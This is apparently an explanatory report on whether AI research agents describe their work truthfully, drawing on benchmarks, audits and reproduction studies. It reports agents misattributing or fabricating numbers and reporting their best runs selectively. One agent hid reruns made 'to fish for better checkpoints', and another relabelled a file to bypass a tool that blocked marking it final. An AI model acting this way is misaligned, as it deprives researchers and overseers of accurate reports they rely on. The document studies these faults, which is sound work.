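The researchers could test whether the bias comes from the search or the final choice by taking the log of each finished run and comparing the results picked by the agent itself, by a fresh agent with no stated belief, and by a fixed rule such as taking the median estimate. If the gap between believers and sceptics disappeared when a fresh agent chose, the bias would come mainly from the final choice. If the gap remained even under the fixed rule, the search itself would be biased, and changing who picks the result would not fix it.

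The study should include real data, shuffled data and simulated data with a known effect. With real data alone, it could show that beliefs lead agents to different conclusions, but not which agents end up further from the truth. It should also use several companies' models, since Claude Code and Codex responded so differently to the same request. The test should be repeated when new models come out, because newer models have already overtaken those used in the experiments described here.

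## Do agents' papers describe the work they did?

Readers can judge an agent's analytical choices only if its paper describes them correctly. An agent may write that it ran a simulation ten times when it ran it nine, or report one experiment's result as another's. In a benchmark published in October 2026, most of the papers written by agents failed a check for such errors.

### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

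Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. Each follow-up had to be unpublished, worth publishing if done well, and possible with only a computer. The 15 problems were in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half of the problems, including this one, have no single score to improve, so the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

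Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. They received the original papers with their code and data, and could search the internet. Lee and colleagues set no time limit. When an agent stopped, they restarted it and asked it to assess whether its work was complete, for up to five rounds.

Each agent submitted a paper, its code and its logs, and the submission had to meet three conditions. Integrity means that the paper describes the work truthfully. For example, every reported number must come from a recorded result. Completeness means that the submission includes everything required, such as a dated plan written before the final tests. Sufficiency means that the results reach the standard the scientist set, such as a method that needs at most half as many measurements as existing ones, which one scientist wanted.

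Lee and colleagues turned these conditions into lists of specific questions. An AI agent drafted the lists and the task descriptions, and the scientists made 112 edits. The agents that wrote the papers could read all the conditions before they started. A judge, another agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then answered every question four times for each submission. A submission passed a question only if at least three of the four answers were favourable, and failing one question meant failing the whole condition.

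None of the 135 papers met all three conditions. On integrity 114 failed, on completeness 134, and on sufficiency all of them.

| Agent | Integrity questions passed | Papers that passed all integrity questions (of 15) | Questions on completeness, results and quality passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 74.9% |
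| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 52.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 44.3% |

The strict rule accounts for some of the failures. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the benchmark in *Beyond fabrication* and counted 2,376 integrity questions, about 18 per paper. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of passing each of 18 questions, it would pass all of them in only 15% of its papers (0.9¹⁸). Claude Opus 5.5's results were roughly in line with these figures.

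But the rule does not explain the results of the bottom six agents. Lee and colleagues also tried a lower threshold of 90% of the questions, which allows one failure in 18. GPT-6 Astra then had 13 acceptable papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nine each, but the other six agents still had none.

### What the papers got wrong

The description did not match the code in 90 papers, some numbers contradicted the recorded results in 85, and 68 papers claimed work the agent had not done. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give typical examples. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine, and another described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never used.

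A missing repetition probably changes little, but a missing term could mean that the results come from a different model than the one described. Both count as integrity failures, so 114 is not a count of papers that reached a wrong conclusion.

Agents faked results outright in only two papers, by writing the results into their code and presenting them as if the code had computed them. In 23 papers, the agent used data reserved for the final test while it was still developing its method, which can make a method look better than it would be on new data.

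To find out why the agents fell short, Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a weak check as proof that its work was done. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments left out one setting for all four. The agent then built its completeness check from that program's list of experiments instead of from the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 experiments complete although four had never run, and the agent relied on it in later reviews.

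In 34 logs, the agent noticed that it had not met a requirement but stopped trying. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method needed too much data and did worse than an existing one on three further materials, then based the paper on those results. The agent failed to finish the task but acknowledged it. In 21 logs, the agent made the task smaller without permission, such as by running fewer experiments. That becomes an integrity problem only if the paper still describes the original plan.

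Papers that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours and those that failed took 9.2, mainly because GPT-6 Astra was both the fastest agent and the most accurate. After adjusting for the agent and the problem, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no clear link between time and integrity. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that working quickly makes agents misdescribe their work.

### Are the wrong numbers invented or misplaced?

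Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand to find out whether fabricated or misattributed numbers were more common. A number is fabricated if no experiment produced it, and misattributed if the agent produced it but reported it for the wrong experiment, metric or run.

They set aside 45 numbers that were settings or had come from errors in extracting the text. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and they found no support anywhere for the last six. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong place.

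One paper, for example, gave an existing method's accuracy as that of the new one. Another gave the result of a single run as the average of three. In a third, the agent reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many of a certain operation, but the 1.57 in its files was a time in seconds.

The last example could also be an invented number that matched by coincidence, which can easily happen because the result files contain so many numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the final digits of reported numbers to make values they knew were wrong, and 88% of those values also appeared somewhere in the files. An entirely made-up number might match less often, because results from the same experiment tend to be close together and changing the final digits keeps a value near them. Still, some of the 47 may be invented.

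The six numbers without support are not necessarily invented either, since an agent may have calculated them while writing and never saved them, or taken them from earlier papers. The labels therefore show that most unsupported numbers have a match in the files, but not how many the agent took from there. It is more likely that the agent did so when the match describes nearly the same thing, as with the accuracy of the existing method.

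### Tracing a number to its source

Finding a paper's number in the agent's files isn't enough to confirm the claim it supports. Suppose an agent compares two methods of forecasting river levels on the Rhine. Its files record an average error of 0.318 metres for the new method and 0.295 metres for the old one. The paper gives the new method's error as 0.274 metres, which the agent measured on the Danube. A program that searches the files for 0.274 finds it and accepts the claim, although the new method did worse than the old one on the Rhine.

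In the labelled samples, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also looks at context. It collects the words around a number in the paper, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. It then compares them with the words attached to each matching number in the files, such as the file name and the column heading. If C is the set of words from the paper and E is the set from the files, the score is

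|C ∩ E| ÷ √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The numerator is the number of words the two sets share. The denominator grows with the total number of words, so long passages don't score well just by being long. Suppose C has 20 words and each entry in the files has eight. An entry that shares five words with the paper scores 0.23, and one that shares two scores 0.09. The checker requires at least 0.12.

The checker also tests whether a good score could be a coincidence. For 0.274, it calculates the best score for each of ten decoys, which are nearby values such as 0.272 and 0.276. If a decoy scores as well as the reported number, the files probably contain many similar entries, and the match is weak evidence. The checker certifies a number only if its score meets the required level and is higher than every decoy's.

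Of the 85 numbers it certified in the labelled samples, 78 (92%) were traceable to the right result. It makes mistakes when the right and wrong sources have similar descriptions. In the river example, the Danube entry might share the words "new", "method", "average" and "error" with the paper. With the word counts above, the entry would score 0.18 and could be certified.

The checker leaves most numbers undecided. It certified only about a quarter, and more than half of the others were traceable too, so a lack of certification is not evidence of an error, let alone of misconduct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the same extracts to Claude Opus 5.5, which accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. Numbers that both accepted were almost always traceable, though a traceable number can still come from a badly designed experiment.

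### How much the verdicts depend on the judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the official judge in *Into the Unknown* and the agent with the best results. Its grades are open to suspicion because earlier research found that language models can recognise their own writing and prefer it. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra because it graded consistently, though consistent grades can still be wrong. It graded a sample of 52 submissions four times each and gave 87% of them the same overall grade every time, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 5.5.

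Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same questions. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two models disagreed on eight papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient on seven of them.

| Agents graded | Integrity questions failed, according to GPT-6 Astra | Integrity questions failed, according to Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
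| OpenAI's | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic's | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Those with downloadable models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Favouritism is unlikely to be the main reason OpenAI's agents came first, since a competitor's model also found the fewest faults in their papers. Claude Opus 5.5 judged papers by Anthropic's agents especially leniently, but with 30 papers this could be chance.

The pass rates are much less certain than the ranking. Nobody has checked which judge was right in the disputed verdicts, so the true number of papers with integrity failures could be well below 114. It could also be higher if both judges missed some failures.

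The scientists read some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them, and the official judge agreed with all 41 of their assessments of whether a paper had achieved its goal. These assessments support the verdicts on the quality of the research. They don't show whether the papers describe the work accurately, because the scientists didn't check the papers against the logs.

### When every number is real

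A paper can mislead even if all its numbers are correct and come from the right experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an example from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a language model. The baseline was SDPO, a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

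Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training and excluded gains outside the task.

When the agents struggled to make progress, both repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. According to Owen and Bye, the logs show that both agents recognised this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

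Reporting only the best run's score is selective reporting. A checker that traces numbers to their sources would not catch it, because the best run did produce that score. In *Into the Unknown*, the official judge recorded a failure on only 5% of the questions about selective reporting, which could mean that the agents rarely did it or that the judge rarely noticed.

People who read only an agent's paper may suspect that it misdescribes the work, but they cannot confirm it. R&D World reports on a trial in which agents took on the research questions of two unpublished conference submissions. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. One reviewer, David Africa, found the methods "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices the agent had made after seeing the data.

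### Evidence that agents leave out of account

A paper usually presents its conclusion as the outcome of weighing the evidence. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often don't reach their conclusions this way. The study covered more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas, from routine calculations to testing hypotheses. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the reasoning records and revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26%. They rarely used several independent tests to support a conclusion.

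Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that the study combined three language models with two kinds of agent software. The choice of model accounted for 41.4% of the variation in performance and behaviour, and the software for 1.5%. The agents kept the same habits even when Ríos-García and colleagues gave them nearly complete examples of successful reasoning to follow.

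These figures do not show how many papers would mislead their readers, because an agent can ignore evidence and still reach the right answer, or ignore something that hardly matters. They may explain why the agents in *Into the Unknown* so often accepted their own work despite signs that something was missing. Behaviour depended so much on the model that results from April 2026 may not apply to later models.

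### Do newer models describe their work better?

In *Into the Unknown*, the newest models did best. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 produced no papers that passed on integrity, while Claude Opus 5.5 produced four. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced six, and its newer GPT-6 Astra produced 11. According to the official judge, none of GPT-6 Astra's papers contradicted its code or recorded results, but one claimed work the model had not done. Progress was not steady, though, as Claude Opus 5 passed a smaller share of the integrity questions than Opus 4.8.

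Claude Opus 5.5 did worse when Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their checker on 99 of the papers, which contained 14,577 numbers. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's, which is no higher than for the older models.

The judge had only two or three questions per paper about where numbers came from, so Claude Opus 5.5 may have reported its main results correctly and been less careful with the rest. But the difference may also lie partly in how the agents write and label their results. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes put many numbers in one sentence, which makes them harder for the checker to match. The checker also certified only about a third of the traceable numbers in the labelled papers, so GPT-6 Astra's numbers must have been unusually easy to match for it to reach 76%. That figure comes from only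 four papers.

A paper with correct numbers can still leave out part of the work. GPT-6 Astra later got the highest score on the InnovationEval test, but its training data had probably included the SDPO paper. The model based its method on SDPO and searched for that name in the code it had received, yet its write-up did not mention SDPO. In *Into the Unknown*, none of its 15 papers met the scientist's standard. Most of them accurately described research that was not good enough.

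### Carelessness or deception?

A wrong number does the same harm to a reader whether the agent was careless or meant to deceive, but how to prevent it depends on the cause. If agents copy numbers incorrectly, a program that inserts them straight from the result files would prevent many of the errors. This wouldn't stop an agent that wanted to mislead its readers, because the agent could put false results in the files.

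Many of the errors in *Into the Unknown* look careless. An agent that reports 400 rounds of training when it ran 320 may have described its original plan. But an agent could also misattribute results knowingly, for example by reporting an old method's accuracy as the new method's.

Logs can show what an agent knew. Claude Fable 5's remark about fishing is hard to explain as an oversight, although Owen and Bye still can't tell whether the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a similar case on the team's own research platform. When a tool blocked an agent from marking its manuscript as final, the agent saved the file again with a label that did so. It knowingly bypassed the rule, but it also explained the workaround in the project's records, so it probably wasn't trying to hide it.

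A log without such remarks is weaker evidence, because the reasons a model writes down do not always match the process that produced its answer. The direction of the errors is another clue. If the 47 misattributed numbers were independent and equally likely to help or harm the paper's argument, 31 or more would help it only about 2% of the time. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not report how many did. Even a large majority could have an innocent explanation, because an agent that checks disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones will miss more of the errors that help its argument.

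An experiment could better distinguish carelessness from deception. Researchers would give agents problems with known answers, half of which are disappointing, and tell some agents that a person will compare the paper with the logs. Careless agents might make fewer errors of every kind when they expect a check. If only the errors that made results look better disappeared, deception would be more likely. The researchers could also ask each agent, before it writes the paper, which run produced each result. An agent that answers correctly and then reports the wrong number has not simply lost track of its work, and the evidence for deception is stronger if this happens mainly when the true result is disappointing.

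## Are agents less reliable than human researchers?

Lee and colleagues found that 90 of 135 papers written by agents did not match their code. This points to a new risk only if papers written by people match their code more often. Reviewers rarely have time to compare a paper with its code, so for a long time there was little evidence about how often human papers match. Agents can now do much of this checking, and they have found many faults in human papers too.

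### An old problem at a lower price

One view is that agents have only made it easier to produce unreliable research, which is an old problem. The main faults in their work all appeared earlier in human research. Simmons and colleagues showed in 2011 how ordinary research choices can turn chance patterns into statistically significant results. A 2015 project replicated only 36% of the psychology studies it repeated. When analysts re-examined 100 social science studies in 2026, about a quarter of the new analyses did not reach the original conclusion. Formulaic papers based on public health data multiplied before agents could carry out whole projects.

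Peer review did not reliably filter out weak work either. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that the AI conference NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

If this view is right, science already has the remedies it needs, such as stricter significance thresholds, shared code and plans fixed in advance. Agents make it more urgent to use them.

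The difference would be one of kind if a safeguard that works for human research failed for agents, however widely people applied it. Independent confirmation could be such a safeguard. Suppose that each of two analysts has a probability p of reaching the wrong conclusion, and that their errors have a correlation of ρ. The probability that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each analyst is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. This rises to 5.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if the correlation is 1, in which case the second analysis adds nothing.

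Human analysts share textbooks and habits, so their errors are correlated too, though agents running on the same model may have more in common. Huang and colleagues' finance experiment cannot show how often two agents make the same mistake, because nobody knows the right answers to its questions.

### Errors in papers written by people

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for errors in 2,500 published AI papers. It counted only objective errors, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and not matters of judgement such as novelty. One model listed possible errors and a second removed those it classified as false alarms. An average of 4.7 errors per paper remained, and 99.2% of the papers had at least one.

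The researchers checked 316 of these errors themselves and confirmed 263, or 83%. To find out how many errors the system missed, they planted 90 in copies of their own papers, and it caught 60%. If both rates hold for all 2,500 papers, the true average is higher than the reported one:

4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5 errors per paper

Most of the errors were minor, but the system flagged at least one potentially substantive error in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where the papers appeared. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the dataset had about 300,000.

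People made many of these errors without AI. Papers from the 2018 ICLR conference, written before language models could draft research papers, averaged 4.1 errors. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. AI writing tools spread during those years, but the field also grew very quickly, and the study does not separate the two explanations.

*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* provides a closer counterpart to Lee and colleagues' figure. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used agents to compare 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers with their code, but the agents could retrieve code for only 87. In those 87, the agents found 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as medium or high severity. The most common discrepancies were missing code and differences between what the paper described and what the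 code did. Eleven machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged 10% to be wrong or trivial.

So mismatches between papers and code are common in human research too. The two studies can't show whether agents or humans make more of them, because they used different checklists and thresholds for what counts as a mismatch. Some of the NeurIPS researchers had probably also used AI to write their code.

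### Why a failed reproduction may not be the authors' fault

Reading code can reveal missing files and contradictions, but only running it shows whether it produces the published results. In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published an audit in which agents tried to reproduce the results of the 168 papers chosen for talks at the ICML conference by running their code. These papers were the top 0.7% of nearly 24,000 submissions.

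According to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), 92 of the papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers, and more than 80% in only eight. One paper's main selling point was a method that trained 0.77% of a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but the model the researchers released had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many.

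The other claims are not necessarily false. The median paper scored 28% to 30%, but this counts experiments that the agents never ran, stopped early or could not fit on their hardware. Without those experiments, the median was 42% to 50%, according to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). SAI estimated that fully rerunning one paper would cost about $8,900 at the median and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat their experiments exactly.

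In a larger project, volunteers used agents to reproduce ICML papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so in each case at least one team must have made a mistake or tested something different. Many participants also had little computing power. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 applicants.

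*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a way to catch mistakes in reproductions. In one case it mentions, the organisers withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Before the audit of 36 conference papers, their authors stated which results their code should reproduce and what might prevent this, such as private data or a very long running time. An agent then checked 133 tables and figures, and people reviewed every complaint before it went to the authors.

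The agent failed to reproduce 85 of the 133 results (64%), but in 68 of those cases the audit found no reason to ask the authors for a correction or explanation. The other 17 failures, 13% of all results, needed a response. The 13% figure is a better guide to faults in the authors' materials, but it doesn't mean the other results were right. For example, outsiders can't check a result if its data are private.

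A successful reproduction can also be misleading. Three of the 48 successful checks also led to a request. A program may recreate a table from saved numbers without repeating the experiment. Dong and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents that lacked the necessary materials sometimes took the numbers from the paper itself. An audit that rewards agents for reproducing results could therefore make human research look better than it is.

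### Hundreds of agents in one research community

Comparing agents directly with human researchers requires judging their papers by the same standard. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, does this on a large scale. Maier (2026) describes its design in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents produced 936 studies and shared them, with their code and data, on a common server. The project grew from one laboratory to five, then to 35. People in these laboratories chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers.

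Most of the studies involved training or examining small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. The agents also kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected mistakes in their claims before publishing. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. This low share is a promising sign because human researchers often leave negative results unpublished, although the project gave negative results the same credit as positive ones.

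The researchers matched 202 agent studies with 202 human preprints from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models rated the full texts on a ten-point scale without seeing who had written them.

| Quality rated | Agents' average score minus the human average |
|---|---|
| Claims no stronger than the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
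| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's. That is true of the average ratings, but the agents' entire advantage came from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that the procedure mattered more than whether the researcher was an agent, and that people who followed it might have scored just as well.

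The ratings are also uncertain. The two judges read the papers but did not run the code, so a careful description of a broken experiment could earn a high score. All 21 judging set-ups that the researchers tested with text alone failed a simple check using passages with scrambled words. It is less of a concern that the judges might favour their own model's writing, because they were Google models and about two-thirds of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

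The agents were much better at recording numbers than at interpreting them. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a statistically nonsignificant result as proof of no effect. Such a result may only mean that the study was too small or imprecise to detect an effect, as with Agent B in Fa and Culjak's vitamin D demonstration. For the same reason, the lack of a significant difference between the other 34 laboratories and the human preprints does not show that the two groups were equally good.

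Human researchers also misread null results in this way, so someone would have to count the mistake in human abstracts to show that agents are worse. But if agents report more null results than people do, they will have more chances to make it.

The gap in originality was larger in a second comparison, which covered continual learning, the study of how AI systems can keep learning without losing what they already know. The researchers compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers that leading conferences had accepted. Among the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agent studies. The human papers were also more likely to propose a solution that beat the best existing one (76% compared with 11%).

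The human papers in that comparison had passed conference review, which favors new methods, but the agent studies had gone through no such review. The comparison with preprints is fairer in this respect, because researchers can post preprints without passing peer review.

### What the original authors thought

Kirgis and colleagues, who ran the trial in which David Africa found an agent's methods "bizarre", relied on judges who knew the subject unusually well rather than on general ratings. They gave two agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.8, the research question of one unpublished NeurIPS submission each. One question was how to describe and control a language model's character traits, and the other was how to detect when a model receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its use of the model, and computing power for experiments. An author of the original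 submission then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The first paper scored 2 out of 6 and the second scored 1. Earlier experiments had shown that conference reviewing is noisy, but these scores were far from the borderline. The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, fixed technical faults and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors also found a few of the agents' minor results interesting.

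The agents were weakest at deciding what to test and when to give up on an idea. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents rejected promising ideas based on small or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed. Many of the abstracts in Ahmad and colleagues' study contained the same kind of leap.

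Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, so a lack of resources does not explain their mistakes. AI reviewers also raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. GPT-5.6 Sol, working with OpenAI's Codex on one of the questions, made nearly all of the same mistakes.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Yet none of Claude Opus 4.8's 15 papers passed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*. The two findings are compatible because that check also counted careless mismatches that didn't strengthen the paper's argument. Both are consistent with many of this model's errors coming from carelessness,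 though Kirgis and colleagues studied only a handful of runs.

The evaluation shows that these agents fell short of good human research, not that they did worse than the average researcher. The human researchers had spent months on their questions, and nobody asked another human team to answer them in six days. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models may do better. Some describe their work more accurately, but that would not have made up for the poor research decisions in these two papers.

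### What a fair comparison needs

Most available comparisons differ in which papers they count. SAI examined papers that had beaten more than 99% of submissions, while Lee and colleagues counted everything their agents submitted. Counting every agent submission favours people, who don't submit their failed drafts. On the other hand, people normally choose questions they expect to answer, and Lee and colleagues gave their agents problems that other scientists had chosen.

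The many-analyst experiments avoid both problems by giving agents and people the same question and data and counting every result. They are the fairest comparisons so far of how much conclusions vary. They can't compare accuracy, because the true answer is usually unknown.

A decisive study would randomly assign questions to people working without AI, people using agents, and agents working alone. The people using agents matter most in practice, because a person usually decides what an agent investigates and whether to publish the result. That person might catch the agent's mistakes or ask it for a more convenient answer.

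Some questions would use simulated data with a known answer. Others would concern real experiments that a separate team was about to repeat, so that new data could test the conclusions. All three groups would get the same reward for an interesting result, since people and agents may both behave better when nothing depends on the outcome. Each group would submit every draft and analysis as well as the final paper. Specialists would check each paper against its code without knowing which group had produced it, using the same list of errors for every paper.

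The study would have to be large. Suppose that 20% of one group's papers contain a serious error and 30% of the other's do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, the study would need about 290 papers in each group. If each paper takes a person one month, the papers written without AI would take about 24 person-years. Using analyses that take a few days would make the study feasible, but it would leave out the long projects in which Kirgis and colleagues' agents did so badly.

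To find out whether agents differ in kind from people in the mistakes they make, researchers would need to have several people and several agents answer each question independently. Some questions are hard for everyone, so two people will sometimes make the same mistake. If two agents make the same mistake much more often than two people who are equally accurate on average, then agreement between agents is weaker evidence than agreement between people. The researchers should test pairs of agents running on different companies' models separately, because using a second model would be an easy remedy if its errors differ from the first's.

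## Can reviewers find the faults?

A reviewer can find a fault only if it has left a trace in the material the reviewer receives. That material differs for three kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the text | The percentages in a breakdown add up to 108 | The paper, and sometimes the works it cites |
| Mismatch between the paper and the work | The program looked up the answers it was supposed to predict | The code, data and logs |
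| Selective reporting | The agent ran 100 analyses and reported one | A record of every analysis, including the discarded ones |

Journals and conferences mostly send reviewers the paper alone.

### Errors that a careful reader could spot

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested whether twelve AI reviewers could find 357 errors they had planted in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a number in the abstract that differed from the main text in the second decimal place, to blatant, such as a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion.

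The choice of model mattered most, so knowing that an AI reviewed a paper is of little use without knowing which one. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions raised Claude's share to 53% and Gemini's to 37%, but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Two small models designed for reviewing found less than 3%.

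For most of the reviewers, usually less than 10% of complaints about the unaltered papers were clearly wrong. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Of those made by the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

In astrophysics, misquoted sources were the hardest errors to find. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, has to fetch and read the cited papers. It found 47% of these errors, while no other reviewer found more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. Skepthical didn't have this lead in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better.

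Human reviewers miss errors too, and AI may now review manuscripts better than they do. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid academics. GPT-5.5 and a group of former journal editors, who weren't told who wrote each review, preferred the AI's. The AI's reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

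The August 2026 study *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* is much less favourable, reporting that AI reviewers missed verified errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received. The two studies measured different things, since a review can be helpful and well argued yet miss a particular error. Neither result applies to faults that leave no trace in the manuscript.

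### A task that no model could have memorised

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines such faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. Existing datasets would have been a poor test because a language model may have seen them, and the best results on them, in training.

Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether the row is "accept" or "reject". The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The research system has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

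Machine-learning researchers normally divide their examples into three sets. They use the training set to fit a program, the validation set to choose between versions, and the test set only once, to measure how well the final version works on new examples. Luo and colleagues tested for four faults. They had made all the data, so they knew what an honest result should look like.

They first tested whether the systems chose easy datasets to make their methods look good. Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets with meaningless names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty when it saw only the names. When it also saw the best earlier score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level.

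Luo and colleagues next tested for peeking at the test data during training. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would suggest that the program had seen the altered labels.

Neither system peeked. In 20 runs of each, one of Agent Laboratory's scores and five of The AI Scientist v2's exceeded the limit, and three of these six reached 100%. The systems got these scores by using only part of the data or by generating their own data, which would contain none of the reversed labels. Some of the resulting papers didn't mention this, so a reader would have taken 100% as the score on the original task.

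Luo and colleagues also gave the systems two equally good measures of accuracy, one weighted towards rows with many shapes and the other towards rows with many colours. They altered the test labels so that results would look worse on one measure. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it made the results look worse. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it replaced them with its own measures. Luo and colleagues considered these choices arbitrary and found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

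### How an internal score produces selective reporting

Both systems had the fourth fault, selective reporting. Each system tries several versions of an experiment, and a language model scores or compares them to select which to develop or report. In both systems, that model had access to the test results.

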